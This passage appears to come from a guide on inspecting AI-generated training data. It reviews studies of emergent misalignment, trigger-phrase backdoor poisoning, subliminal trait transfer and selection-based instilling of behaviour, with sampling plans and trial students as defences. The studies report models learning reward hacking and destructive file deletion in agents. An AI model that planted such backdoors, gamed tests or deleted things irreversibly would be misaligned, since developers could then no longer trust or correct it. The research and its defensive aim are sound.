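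To measure accuracy, a developer needs a more reliable check than the judges, such as an expert who can rerun the code or inspect the files an agent changed. The items on which the judges disagree are worth reading because there are few of them and many contain real defects. But the expert also needs a random sample of the items both judges passed, because those include the defects both missed.

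## How many missed examples change the student

In the example of a million items, 100 defects remain after filtering, so the residual defect rate q is 0.01%. Whether a developer should accept this rate depends on how the student's behaviour changes with the defects it trains on, so setting a tolerance limit without some knowledge of this relation is guesswork.

Harm to the student could plausibly depend on missed defects in four ways. It may rise in proportion to their share of the data, or stay near zero until that share passes a threshold. It may depend on the number of defects, however much good data surrounds them. Or it may rise and then fall as the share grows. The difference matters if, for example, a developer adds another million good items to a million-item set containing 100 defects. This roughly halves the harm if harm is proportional to the share, does nothing if only the number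 counts, and could increase the harm if it rises and then falls with the share.

### Mixtures of correct and incorrect answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model learns broad misbehaviour from narrow bad examples.

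In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of the health advice in its training data was subtly wrong. With code, it took 75% insecure answers to have the same effect. They warn that this range is "not a lower bound", because earlier researchers had changed models by poisoning much smaller shares of the training data.

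Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with five mixtures, also on GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. An LLM judge scored answers to questions outside the training subject from 1 (harmless) to 5 (evil). These are the percentages that scored 4 or 5:

| Incorrect share of the training data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors | Code |
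|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 50%, 25% or 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The apparent threshold between 50% and 75% is uncertain because the zeros may come from small samples. The percentages match fractions of about 40 answers (2.3% is 1 in 43, and 22.5% is 9 in 40). If the judge graded only about 40 answers per model, a model with a true rate of 7% would still score zero about one time in twenty. The paper also describes the effect of 10 to 25% incorrect data inconsistently, as insignificant in one place and as an order-of-magnitude rise in dangerous outputs in another.

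Harm within the training subject appeared at lower shares of incorrect data. When half of the finance data had obvious errors, 10% of the model's financial answers were dangerous, but none of its answers to the unrelated questions scored as evil. For code, the share of poor or dangerous answers was 3%, 5%, 10%, 29% and 49% as the incorrect share rose from 10% to 90%, compared with 4% for the original model. A developer who worries about faked test results in coding tasks therefore needs a stricter limit than one who worries only about broad malice.

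Neither experiment can separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of their number, because the total number of examples never changed. In a set of 6,000, 25% is always 1,500 examples. The experiments also didn't test rates close to those that a filter leaves behind. At a residual rate of 0.01%, a set of 6,000 would contain less than one bad example on average.

### A threshold that moves with the test

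Wang and colleagues also found signs of change below their threshold. They identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it makes GPT-4o misbehave. The feature became substantially more active after training on data that was 5% bad, while the model's misalignment score was still 0%.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that such a change can affect behaviour when the prompt resembles the training data. They trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked them eight standard questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Then they added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the training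 code. The rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. Even the model trained on 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers.

The threshold is therefore above 90% when measured with the standard questions, and at or below 5% when measured with the coding prompt. The harm hardly grew as the share of bad data rose from 20% to 90%, so the two were far from proportional. On some individual questions, the rate fell as the share of insecure code rose, and repeated training runs suggest this was not chance.

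In a second experiment, 20% of the recipes in one training set were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The GPT-4o student gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

Generated training data often consists mostly of good items, with the defects clustered in one kind of task, such as repairing software whose tests have a loophole. The good items may then teach the student to behave well everywhere except on that task. A developer who measures the effect of defects with general questions will set the tolerance limit too high.

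Later training on good data can also hide misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still misbehave on code-like prompts after further training on 10,000 examples of good chat.

### Unsafe images

The best evidence that the share matters comes from image generators. *No Safe Dose* describes an experiment in which researchers trained the same model on sets of images that differed in size and in the share of unsafe ones. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 90% of which tried to elicit an unsafe image. With sets of about 8 million images, the results were:

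| Unsafe share of the training images | Unsafe share of the outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Unsafe outputs increase fastest when the training data contains few unsafe examples. Going from 0% to 1.2% unsafe images added about 3.3 percentage points of unsafe outputs for each point of unsafe training data. Between 5% and 9.6%, each point added only 0.2. If text behaves the same way, halving a high defect rate would reduce unsafe outputs only slightly, and each defect removed would make more difference as the rate approached zero.

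Two comparisons separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number. When a training set of about 8 million images contained 96,000 unsafe ones (1.2%), 20.6% of outputs were unsafe. With the same number in a set of 1 million (9.6%), 26.2% of outputs were unsafe. When a set of 1 million contained only 12,000 unsafe images (1.2%), the figure was 21.5%, which is not significantly different from the result for 8 million.

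Every model trained for the same number of steps, so images in a smaller set were repeated more often. The 96,000 unsafe images appeared about eight times as often in training on the smaller set. To check whether this repetition explained the result, the researchers trained on a set with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. The share of unsafe outputs rose only slightly, from 18.4% to 18.8%. The researchers still limit their conclusion to a fixed training budget.

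Even after the researchers discarded every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe. They suspect that the model can combine things it learned from individually safe images, such as a person and a wound. Fine-tuning the model from the first row of the table on an entirely safe set of real images raised its rate of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 25.3%. Since the total harm would be above zero even with no defects in the data, the useful quantity for a developer setting a tolerance limit is the extra harm compared with a student trained on the cleanest data available.

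The effect appeared only on prompts that sought unsafe images. On harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe outputs. The effect also varied by type of unsafe content, which a single defect rate would hide. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the set with 1.2% contamination but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4 extra points, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8.

### Why proportional harm is not a safe default

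In the absence of data, a developer might assume that halving the defects halves the harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give a reason to doubt this. They express the relation as a power law:

harm ≈ C × p^a

Here p is the share of bad data, C is a constant and a is the exponent. If a is 1, harm is proportional to p.

There is a proof that, for a smooth model, the harm from a small share p of bad training data should normally grow as p^a with a = 2. Training on clean data brings the model's prediction error to a minimum, and adding the bad data shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to p. Near the minimum, the increase in error is proportional to the square of that shift, and so to p². Cutting the share of bad data from 1% to 0.1% would then reduce the harm a hundredfold.

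But when they trained real language models on partly corrupted text, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. Their theory can produce exponents below 2 when much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. With an exponent of 0.5, the same tenfold cut in bad data would reduce the harm only about threefold.

The harm in this work is poorer prediction of clean text. The argument for a = 2 requires that clean training directly minimise the harm, which it does here. But clean training doesn't directly minimise the rate of sabotage or deception, so the exponent for unsafe behaviour could be quite different.

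### A fixed number of examples

Other experiments suggest that the number of bad examples matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports on 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach the models to write gibberish only after a particular trigger phrase, a type of behaviour called a backdoor.

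The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If that share determined whether the backdoor worked, the largest models should have been much harder to affect.

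The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, which is closer to how a student learns from a teacher. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. For a given number of planted examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the backdoor worked.

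A developer shouldn't treat 250 as a universal safety limit. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The planted documents also all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas a teacher's 250 accidental defects might include 40 faked tests, 30 dangerous answers and many one-off mistakes. Each behaviour would have far fewer than 250 examples, so the student might learn none of them. On the other hand, a student may already have some tendency to fake test results, while no ordinary model writes gibberish on cue, so fewer than 250 examples might be enough to make faking a habit.

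Counting defects also treats them all as equally harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to emergent misalignment. It reports that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but that the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes. Fifty defects could therefore do more damage than a different hundred, and the worst fifty for one student may not be the worst for another.

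### Dilution with and without a marker

Good data dilutes the harm in some experiments and not in others. This may be partly because the bad examples sometimes share a feature that the good ones lack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, tested this with risky financial advice. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the bad advice alone or with 30,000 ordinary instructions. In some runs, every bad example carried a distinctive system prompt, either a request to be malicious or a meaningless tag. Before this training, the model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time.

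| Bad examples | Marker on the bad examples | Good examples | Misaligned answers without the marker | Misaligned answers with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | 0 | 19–25% | – |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | 3–6% | – |
| 1,500 | Request to be malicious | 30,000 | 3–5% | 49–54% |
| 6,000 | Meaningless tag | 30,000 | At most 4% | 39–44% |

Without a marker, the good examples reduced misalignment to about its original level, even though the student still trained on all 1,500 bad examples. With a marker, the student behaved normally except when the marker appeared. The good examples never contained the marker, so they did not train the student to behave well when it was present.

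This would explain why the number of examples mattered most in the backdoor experiments, where every planted document contained a trigger. This explanation fits the image results less well, because captions presumably mark many unsafe images too.

Accidental defects could fall into either group. Scattered lapses by a teacher have little in common except the misbehaviour, and good data may outweigh them. Defects that come from one software environment, one prompt template or one teacher share a feature, and the student may learn to associate the misbehaviour with it.

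### Good data that strengthens bad data

In the financial experiment, the bad examples were harmful on their own. Clarke and colleagues also found cases where bad examples had almost no effect until they were mixed with good data. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 lists, none of which contained a word of German.
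2. The same model, without the German instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. These were the good examples.
3. They trained students on the 5,000 Michael lists alone, or together with up to 100,000 good lists.
4. They asked each student ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name Michael.

A student trained on the Michael lists alone never answered in German. When 100,000 good lists were added, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training does not explain the difference, because a student trained on only the Michael lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required also never used German.

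When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate of German replies rose and then fell as the share of Michael lists increased. The rate was 0% with no Michael lists, peaked at 58.7% when they made up 30% of the data, and returned to 0% when they made up all of it. In a second set of runs, the rate at 30% was only 36.7%, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

The lists carried the German habit by subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that shows no sign of it. But homeopathic learning also occurred with visible traits. Some models take on a 19th-century persona after training on obsolete bird names. Trained only on 600 such names, each requested by Michael, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with names still in use raised this to 71.9%. The LLM judge was lenient, though. When researchers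 reread a sample of the answers it had counted in a related run, only about half showed a coherent persona.

The experiment closest to unsafe training data used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the stated grading criterion instead of doing the task well. Each example had a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The good examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were reward hacks, 6.7% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the grading prompt. When only 20% were reward hacks, the rate was 15.7%. Under the normal prompt it was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

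That increase is real but modest. Clarke and colleagues reported each student's rate at the stage of training where it behaved worst, which slightly inflates the rates. Students trained only on good answers scored 5.4% by the same method.

### A regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. Every Michael list has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). If the student is trained only on these lists, either feature could explain the German. Training tends to make small changes to the student, and the task is a much stronger feature than the name, so the smallest change is to link German to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the student doesn't use German when answering them. The good lists contain the task without the German habit, so including them leaves only the name as an explanation.

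The researchers turn this into a ridge regression, a method that fits a line while penalising large coefficients. Let n_b be the number of bad examples and n_g the number of good ones. Let s measure how closely the good examples resemble the bad ones apart from the trigger, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and b represent the penalty on linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, with a much smaller than b. The share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

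L = 1 / [1 + b/n_b + b/(a + s × n_g)]

For illustration, Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and b = 1,500. With 5,000 bad examples and no good ones, the last term is 1,500/50, or 30, and L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched good examples shrinks that term to 0.015, and L rises to 76%. If the good examples are unrelated (s = 0), L stays at 3% however many the developer adds.

The formula also implies that good data can't make up for a lack of bad data. With 500 bad examples, b/n_b is 3, so L can't exceed 25%. The experiment showed something similar. With 100,000 good lists, the share of German replies at the end of training was:

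| Michael lists | German replies to Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

This table is reassuring about filtering because it shows that removing bad examples reduces the harm when the good data stays fixed. The curve is non-monotone because more bad examples in a set of fixed size leave room for fewer good ones. A dataset with 0.1% defects is on the left side of that curve, where fewer defects mean less harm.

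Several conditions limit the effect. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the lists, German replies fell to 0% in every setting they tried. Replacing all the good number lists with general instructions had the same result. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instructions still had some effect (9.7%), but mathematics problems had none (6.0%). Too much good data could also weaken the trait again. With only 500 Michael lists, German became rare once there were so many good lists that a typical training batch held less than one Michael list.

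The regression leaves out batch size and the training algorithm, even though students trained with a simpler algorithm than the usual one never learned to answer Michael in German. It also predicts that bad examples alone are never enough, but a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the habit from 50,000 or more Michael lists without any good examples. The language experiments used two small models and data the researchers constructed, so nobody knows how often accidental defects meet the conditions.

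### Choosing the two limits

The acceptable quality level (AQL) and the tolerance limit both need a number, and each relation leads to a different one.

If harm is proportional to the share of defects, there is no natural cut-off, so the developer has to decide how much extra misbehaviour to accept and work backwards. Suppose each percentage point of defects adds 3.3 points of unsafe outputs, as it did at the low end of the image experiment, and the developer will accept an extra 0.1 points. The tolerance limit is then 0.1/3.3, or about 0.03% defects. An AQL of 0.01% would match what the filter in the example achieves. If the curve is even steeper near zero, both limits should be lower.

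Sampling is much easier if harm appears only above a threshold share of missed examples. A developer who sees the first signs of harm at 5% might leave a wide margin and choose a tolerance limit of 1% and an AQL of 0.1%. An inspector can distinguish these two levels by reading about 530 items and allowing two defects, with the usual risks of 5% and 10%. But a better-chosen test prompt might have revealed harm at a far lower share.

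If the number of defects matters, the limits become counts for the whole training set. Suppose 100 defects would be acceptable and 250 would be bad. In a set of a million items, these are rates of 0.01% and 0.025%. An inspector needs to sample about 61,000 items, and can allow up to ten defects in the sample. For a larger set, the sample has to grow in proportion. Lots that are acceptable separately can also be unacceptable together. Three lots with 100 defects each would all meet the AQL, but the student would train on 300 defects, which is more than the 250 that would be bad.

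Because of homeopathic learning, an inspector can't derive a defect limit from the lot alone. The inspector can measure the lot's defect rate, but the harm those defects will do depends on what the developer mixes the lot with. A trial student trained only on the suspect lot can look safe and mislead the inspector, as the Michael lists show. It is better to train trial students on the intended mixture, with and without the suspect lot, and to test them on prompts that resemble the lot's own tasks and system prompts.

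Clarke and colleagues point out that the effect could also arise when a student learns from several specialist teachers. If the teacher for one subject has a bad habit and the others don't, the subject could act as the trigger, and a test that left out that subject would miss the problem. They suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data, though they have not tested this. Removing these features would give the student one less easy marker to learn, but a developer can't remove the subject matter.

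## Traits carried by a dataset that contains no bad example

A tolerance limit protects the student model only if the harm comes from defective items. In several experiments, students acquired a teacher model's trait from lots in which no single item showed it. Most of these are cases of subliminal learning, through which students have also learned to answer in German after training on lists of numbers. Some traits were harmless, such as a preference for owls, but one was a tendency to delete files.

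### Lists of numbers from a model that loves owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. Others have since repeated the main experiment on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. To do so, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, followed these steps:

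1. Give a model a system prompt telling it that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers between 0 and 999, and collect 30,000 replies.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, or too many of them, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a student on those replies. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, without the system prompt.
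5. Train a control student on numbers from the model with no favourite animal, and ask both students to name theirs.

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the original paper, reports that a GPT-4.1 student trained on numbers written by its teacher mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When the teacher was misaligned, its student produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

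### The theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved that in a simplified case this has to happen. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the shared starting model, and let the teacher's parameters be θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some set of prompts. Let the matrix J describe how those outputs respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training minimises the squared difference, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is proportional to

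d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student closer whenever the trait has changed the teacher's outputs on those prompts even slightly, whatever the prompts are about.

A model with two parameters, u and v, shows how a student can acquire a preference for owls from data that never mentions them. Suppose the preference depends on v, and the numbers the model writes depend on u + v. The teacher acquired its preference through an increase of 0.1 in v, which also shifted its numbers by 0.1. A student starts with the teacher's original parameters and is trained to match the new numbers. Because u and v affect the numbers equally, training raises each by 0.05, which gives the student half of the teacher's preference for owls.

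The example also shows why the starting model matters. If the student started from a different model, its numbers might depend on u − v. Matching the same shift of 0.1 would then raise u by 0.05 and lower v by 0.05, reducing the student's preference for owls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the one-step case from the same condition, that teacher and student start with identical parameters and so respond identically to a change in any of them.

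Real training takes many steps, and the theorem covers only one. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that applies near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. It adds that as the teacher moves further from that point, the signal at first becomes clearer, but a student may eventually recover a smaller share of the change. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, where the teacher's preference came from a system prompt. The teacher had the same parameters as the student, so d was zero.

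### Steering vectors as an explanation

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers prompted teachers, in which the system prompt acts much like steering. They measured how a prompt such as the owl one shifts the model's internal activations on average, and called this the teacher's steering vector. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

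They then tested whether the vector causes the transfer. When they removed it from the teacher but kept the system prompt, a student trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost no preference for the animal. When they removed the prompt and added only the vector, the student did acquire the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

This account predicts which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how strongly the vector alone could make the original model favour the animal with how strongly a trained student favoured it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model, and students didn't pick up those preferences either. The account also explains why traits fail to transfer between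 different models. A model's vector made the numbers it had generated itself easier for it to predict, but vectors from a second model, OLMo, made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this. They found that students imitate a steering vector when the teacher was steered but not when it was prompted. They used different models and built their vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats" instead of from the system prompt. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. However, they also tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted data but failed.

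Their other experiment supports the idea that a reader could find no meaning in the signal. They added random noise to a model's parameters, then used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The transfer grew 1.9-fold in Gemma and 1.3-fold in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the numbers carried meaningful associations, such as nines for a cat's nine lives.

### Where transfer was weak

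The effect also appeared in the open-weight reproduction, but it was very uneven. In Qwen, training on numbers from a teacher that admired Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from about 0.06% to 78%. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and number lists transmitted traits better than chess moves. But students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. A third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

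van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to carry less of the signal, since a teacher choosing single digits has fewer ways to express a preference. The effect grew stronger as the numbers got shorter. A developer therefore can't assume that a simple output format, such as a multiple-choice letter, is safe.

### An agent that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a potentially damaging habit, deleting things, would transfer from one model to another. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. They then had it write 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. A filter discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "remove", "wipe"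 and "clean". They trained the student, a fresh copy of the same Llama model, only on the remaining plans.

The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the student could archive, report or delete. The student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of that increase came from the training format, which taught students to act at once instead of investigating. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time.

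The gap remained when the tools actually ran and the agent could inspect its environment first. The biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for that control and 6.4% for the original model. Students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete, so the change was in what they did when the instructions left them a choice.

To check whether the filter had missed anything, the researchers had an LLM judge search the 1,200 plans in a filtered set for any hint of disposal. It removed one plan. Three students trained on the remaining plans averaged 41.8%, no lower than the three original students. But scores varied widely between runs. The original students scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the average is only a rough guide to the effect of any one lot.

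### Selection as a signal

The filter itself may have passed on the habit. It removed plans mainly for tasks where the teacher was prone to delete, so those tasks became scarce or disappeared. The table compares the number of prompts that survived with the number expected if the filter had removed the same number of plans at random, assuming the 400 plans were spread evenly over 60 prompts.

| Plans kept, of 400 | Prompts left, of 60 | Prompts expected after random removal | Student's destructive choices |
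|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 22 | 41 | 59.8% |
| 127 | 38 | 55 | 37.8% |
| 245 | 52 | 60 | 8.8% |

An inspector could pass every surviving plan without noticing the missing prompts. Dang and colleagues point out that if the habit spreads through those missing prompts, filtering becomes a means of attack instead of a defence, but they don't claim to have shown that it spreads this way. A teacher with a stronger habit loses more plans to the filter, but it may also pass on more of the habit by another route. Transfer also persisted in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data.

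*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) provides better evidence that selection alone can change a student, because its experiment had no teacher. Long and Paulo generated numbers with an ordinary random number generator, calculated how learning each one would affect a model's answer about its favourite animal, and excluded those that would make their chosen animal a less likely answer. Training on the rest shifted the model's stated favourite. Because the numbers were random before filtering, the shift came entirely from the choice of which ones to exclude.

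They chose those numbers using the student's own parameters, and the best choice differed between models and even between training runs. An ordinary safety filter isn't designed to produce this effect, and any effect it had would probably be much weaker. Still, a developer should record how many items the filter removes for each prompt. If a few prompts lose nearly all their items, the developer can regenerate them with another teacher, or remove those prompts from both the filtered and control data so that the comparison between students is fair.

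### Cheating learned from honest answers

A related experiment used data with a visible connection to the bad behaviour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples that never cheat. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, which the model could pass only by writing a special case for it.

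The researchers used a system prompt to tell the model to pass the tests at any cost, and the model cheated 28% of the time. They generated ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats, leaving 146 examples. They checked many by hand, and found and removed two or three cheats that their LLM judge had missed. They then trained the model on these honest answers without the system prompt.

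After training on examples with the system prompt removed, the model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the prompt in, cheating fell. The data was otherwise the same, so deleting an instruction that looked harmful made the lot worse.

The likely cause is the reasoning before each answer. According to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered working around the incorrect test and then wrote the correct function. Without the system prompt, the student learned to think about the tests unprompted, which sometimes led it to cheat.

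Other models also cheated more after training on the same answers without the prompt than with it, so the effect wasn't purely subliminal. GPT-4.1 already cheated often, and training on the honest answers reduced its cheating, though by less than training with the prompt did. Nobody in the discussion of the post had yet tried training on the answers without the reasoning, which would show how much of the effect depends on the reasoning.

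The defect rate in this lot was zero if the rule covers only the final code, but perhaps 20% if it also covers suspicious reasoning, since the researchers judged two of ten randomly chosen passages to be clearly suspicious. A stricter written rule would therefore have caught part of this problem, though no rule about the content of an item would have caught the trait in the owl example.

### What the sampling plan still proves

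Suppose an inspector reads all N items in such a lot, makes no mistakes and finds no defects. The defect rate p is then exactly 0, and every sampling plan (n, c) accepts the lot with probability 1. The operating characteristic curve is correct, because it should pass through 100% at p = 0. The rule of three is also correct, since p is below any upper bound it could give. Training on the lot still changes the student, and reading more items can't help because none of them is defective.

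When a dataset carries a trait but contains no bad example, the defect is in the lot as a whole. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 5,200 times in 10,000 tosses, no single toss is defective, but the total is four standard errors above the number expected from a fair coin. An inspector who classified each toss as good or bad would learn nothing about the coin, however many tosses they examined.

Whether a lot is defective depends partly on which student model is trained on it. The same number sequences that give one model a preference for owls may leave another unchanged. A decision to accept or reject a lot is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the student's starting model.

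Inspecting individual items would still fail if a defect were redefined as any item that makes the student worse. In the theorem's simplified case, every output that the trait has altered moves the student a little towards the teacher. Nearly the whole lot could then be defective under that definition, but an inspector still couldn't tell one of its items from a harmless list of numbers.

### How much this matters in practice

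The effect mostly needs the teacher and student to share a starting model, so the risk may be smaller for the many developers who use a teacher from another company. Others train a model on its own output or on that of a sibling. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that starting the student from the teacher's parameters, which is the risky arrangement, often improves distillation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits also crossed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. In the deletion experiment, a Qwen student with a Llama teacher chose destructive actions 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% before training, though one of its three runs fell to 3.6%.

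Critics also call the effect fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a parameter matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Each weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

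Transfer of the trait also depended on using the same system prompt as in training. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, under Qwen's default system prompt, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

Both conditions are common in practice, since LoRA is widely used and a product often runs under one fixed system prompt. Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA. But the evidence from open-weight models, including the deletion experiment, comes almost entirely from LoRA. A developer who updates all of a student's parameters probably faces a smaller risk, though nobody has measured it on a frontier model. Testing under the wrong system prompt could also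 miss a trait that later appears in use.

Most of the traits in these experiments are harmless, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals are simplistic. The experiments with misaligned number lists and the deletion habit partly address this limitation. *Beyond Owls* (2026) does too. It trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student could already count letters to some extent, so the experiment shows that subliminal learning can strengthen an ability, but not that it can create one. This still matters for safety, because many models already have some tendency to flatter users or fake a test result, which subliminal learning could strengthen.

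### Training a trial student

The most direct way to test a whole lot is to train a model on it and observe the model's behaviour. Manufacturers similarly test a delivery of bullets by firing some of them. Training leaves the text intact, but the developer must do an extra training run and then discard the trial student. This can take little compute. Dang and colleagues ran every experiment on one GPU, and none took more than about six hours.

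Using a smaller trial student would save money but make the test less sensitive. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher taught a 3-billion-parameter student, destructive choices rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 34 for a student identical to the teacher. One of the three small students made no destructive choices. The trial student should therefore start from the same parameters as the real one and use the same training method and system prompt. If the real run is too expensive to copy, a shorter trial run is probably safer than a smaller model.

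The test also needs a control student trained on similar data from a teacher without the suspected trait. Without the control in the deletion experiment, a developer would have attributed the whole increase to the teacher's habit, when part of it came from the format of the plans.

Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected the result much more than the seed used in training. Two lots generated by the same teacher from the same prompts can therefore have very different effects on a model trained on them. Repeated trials on one lot are weak evidence about the next, so a developer who relies on this test has to run it on every lot.

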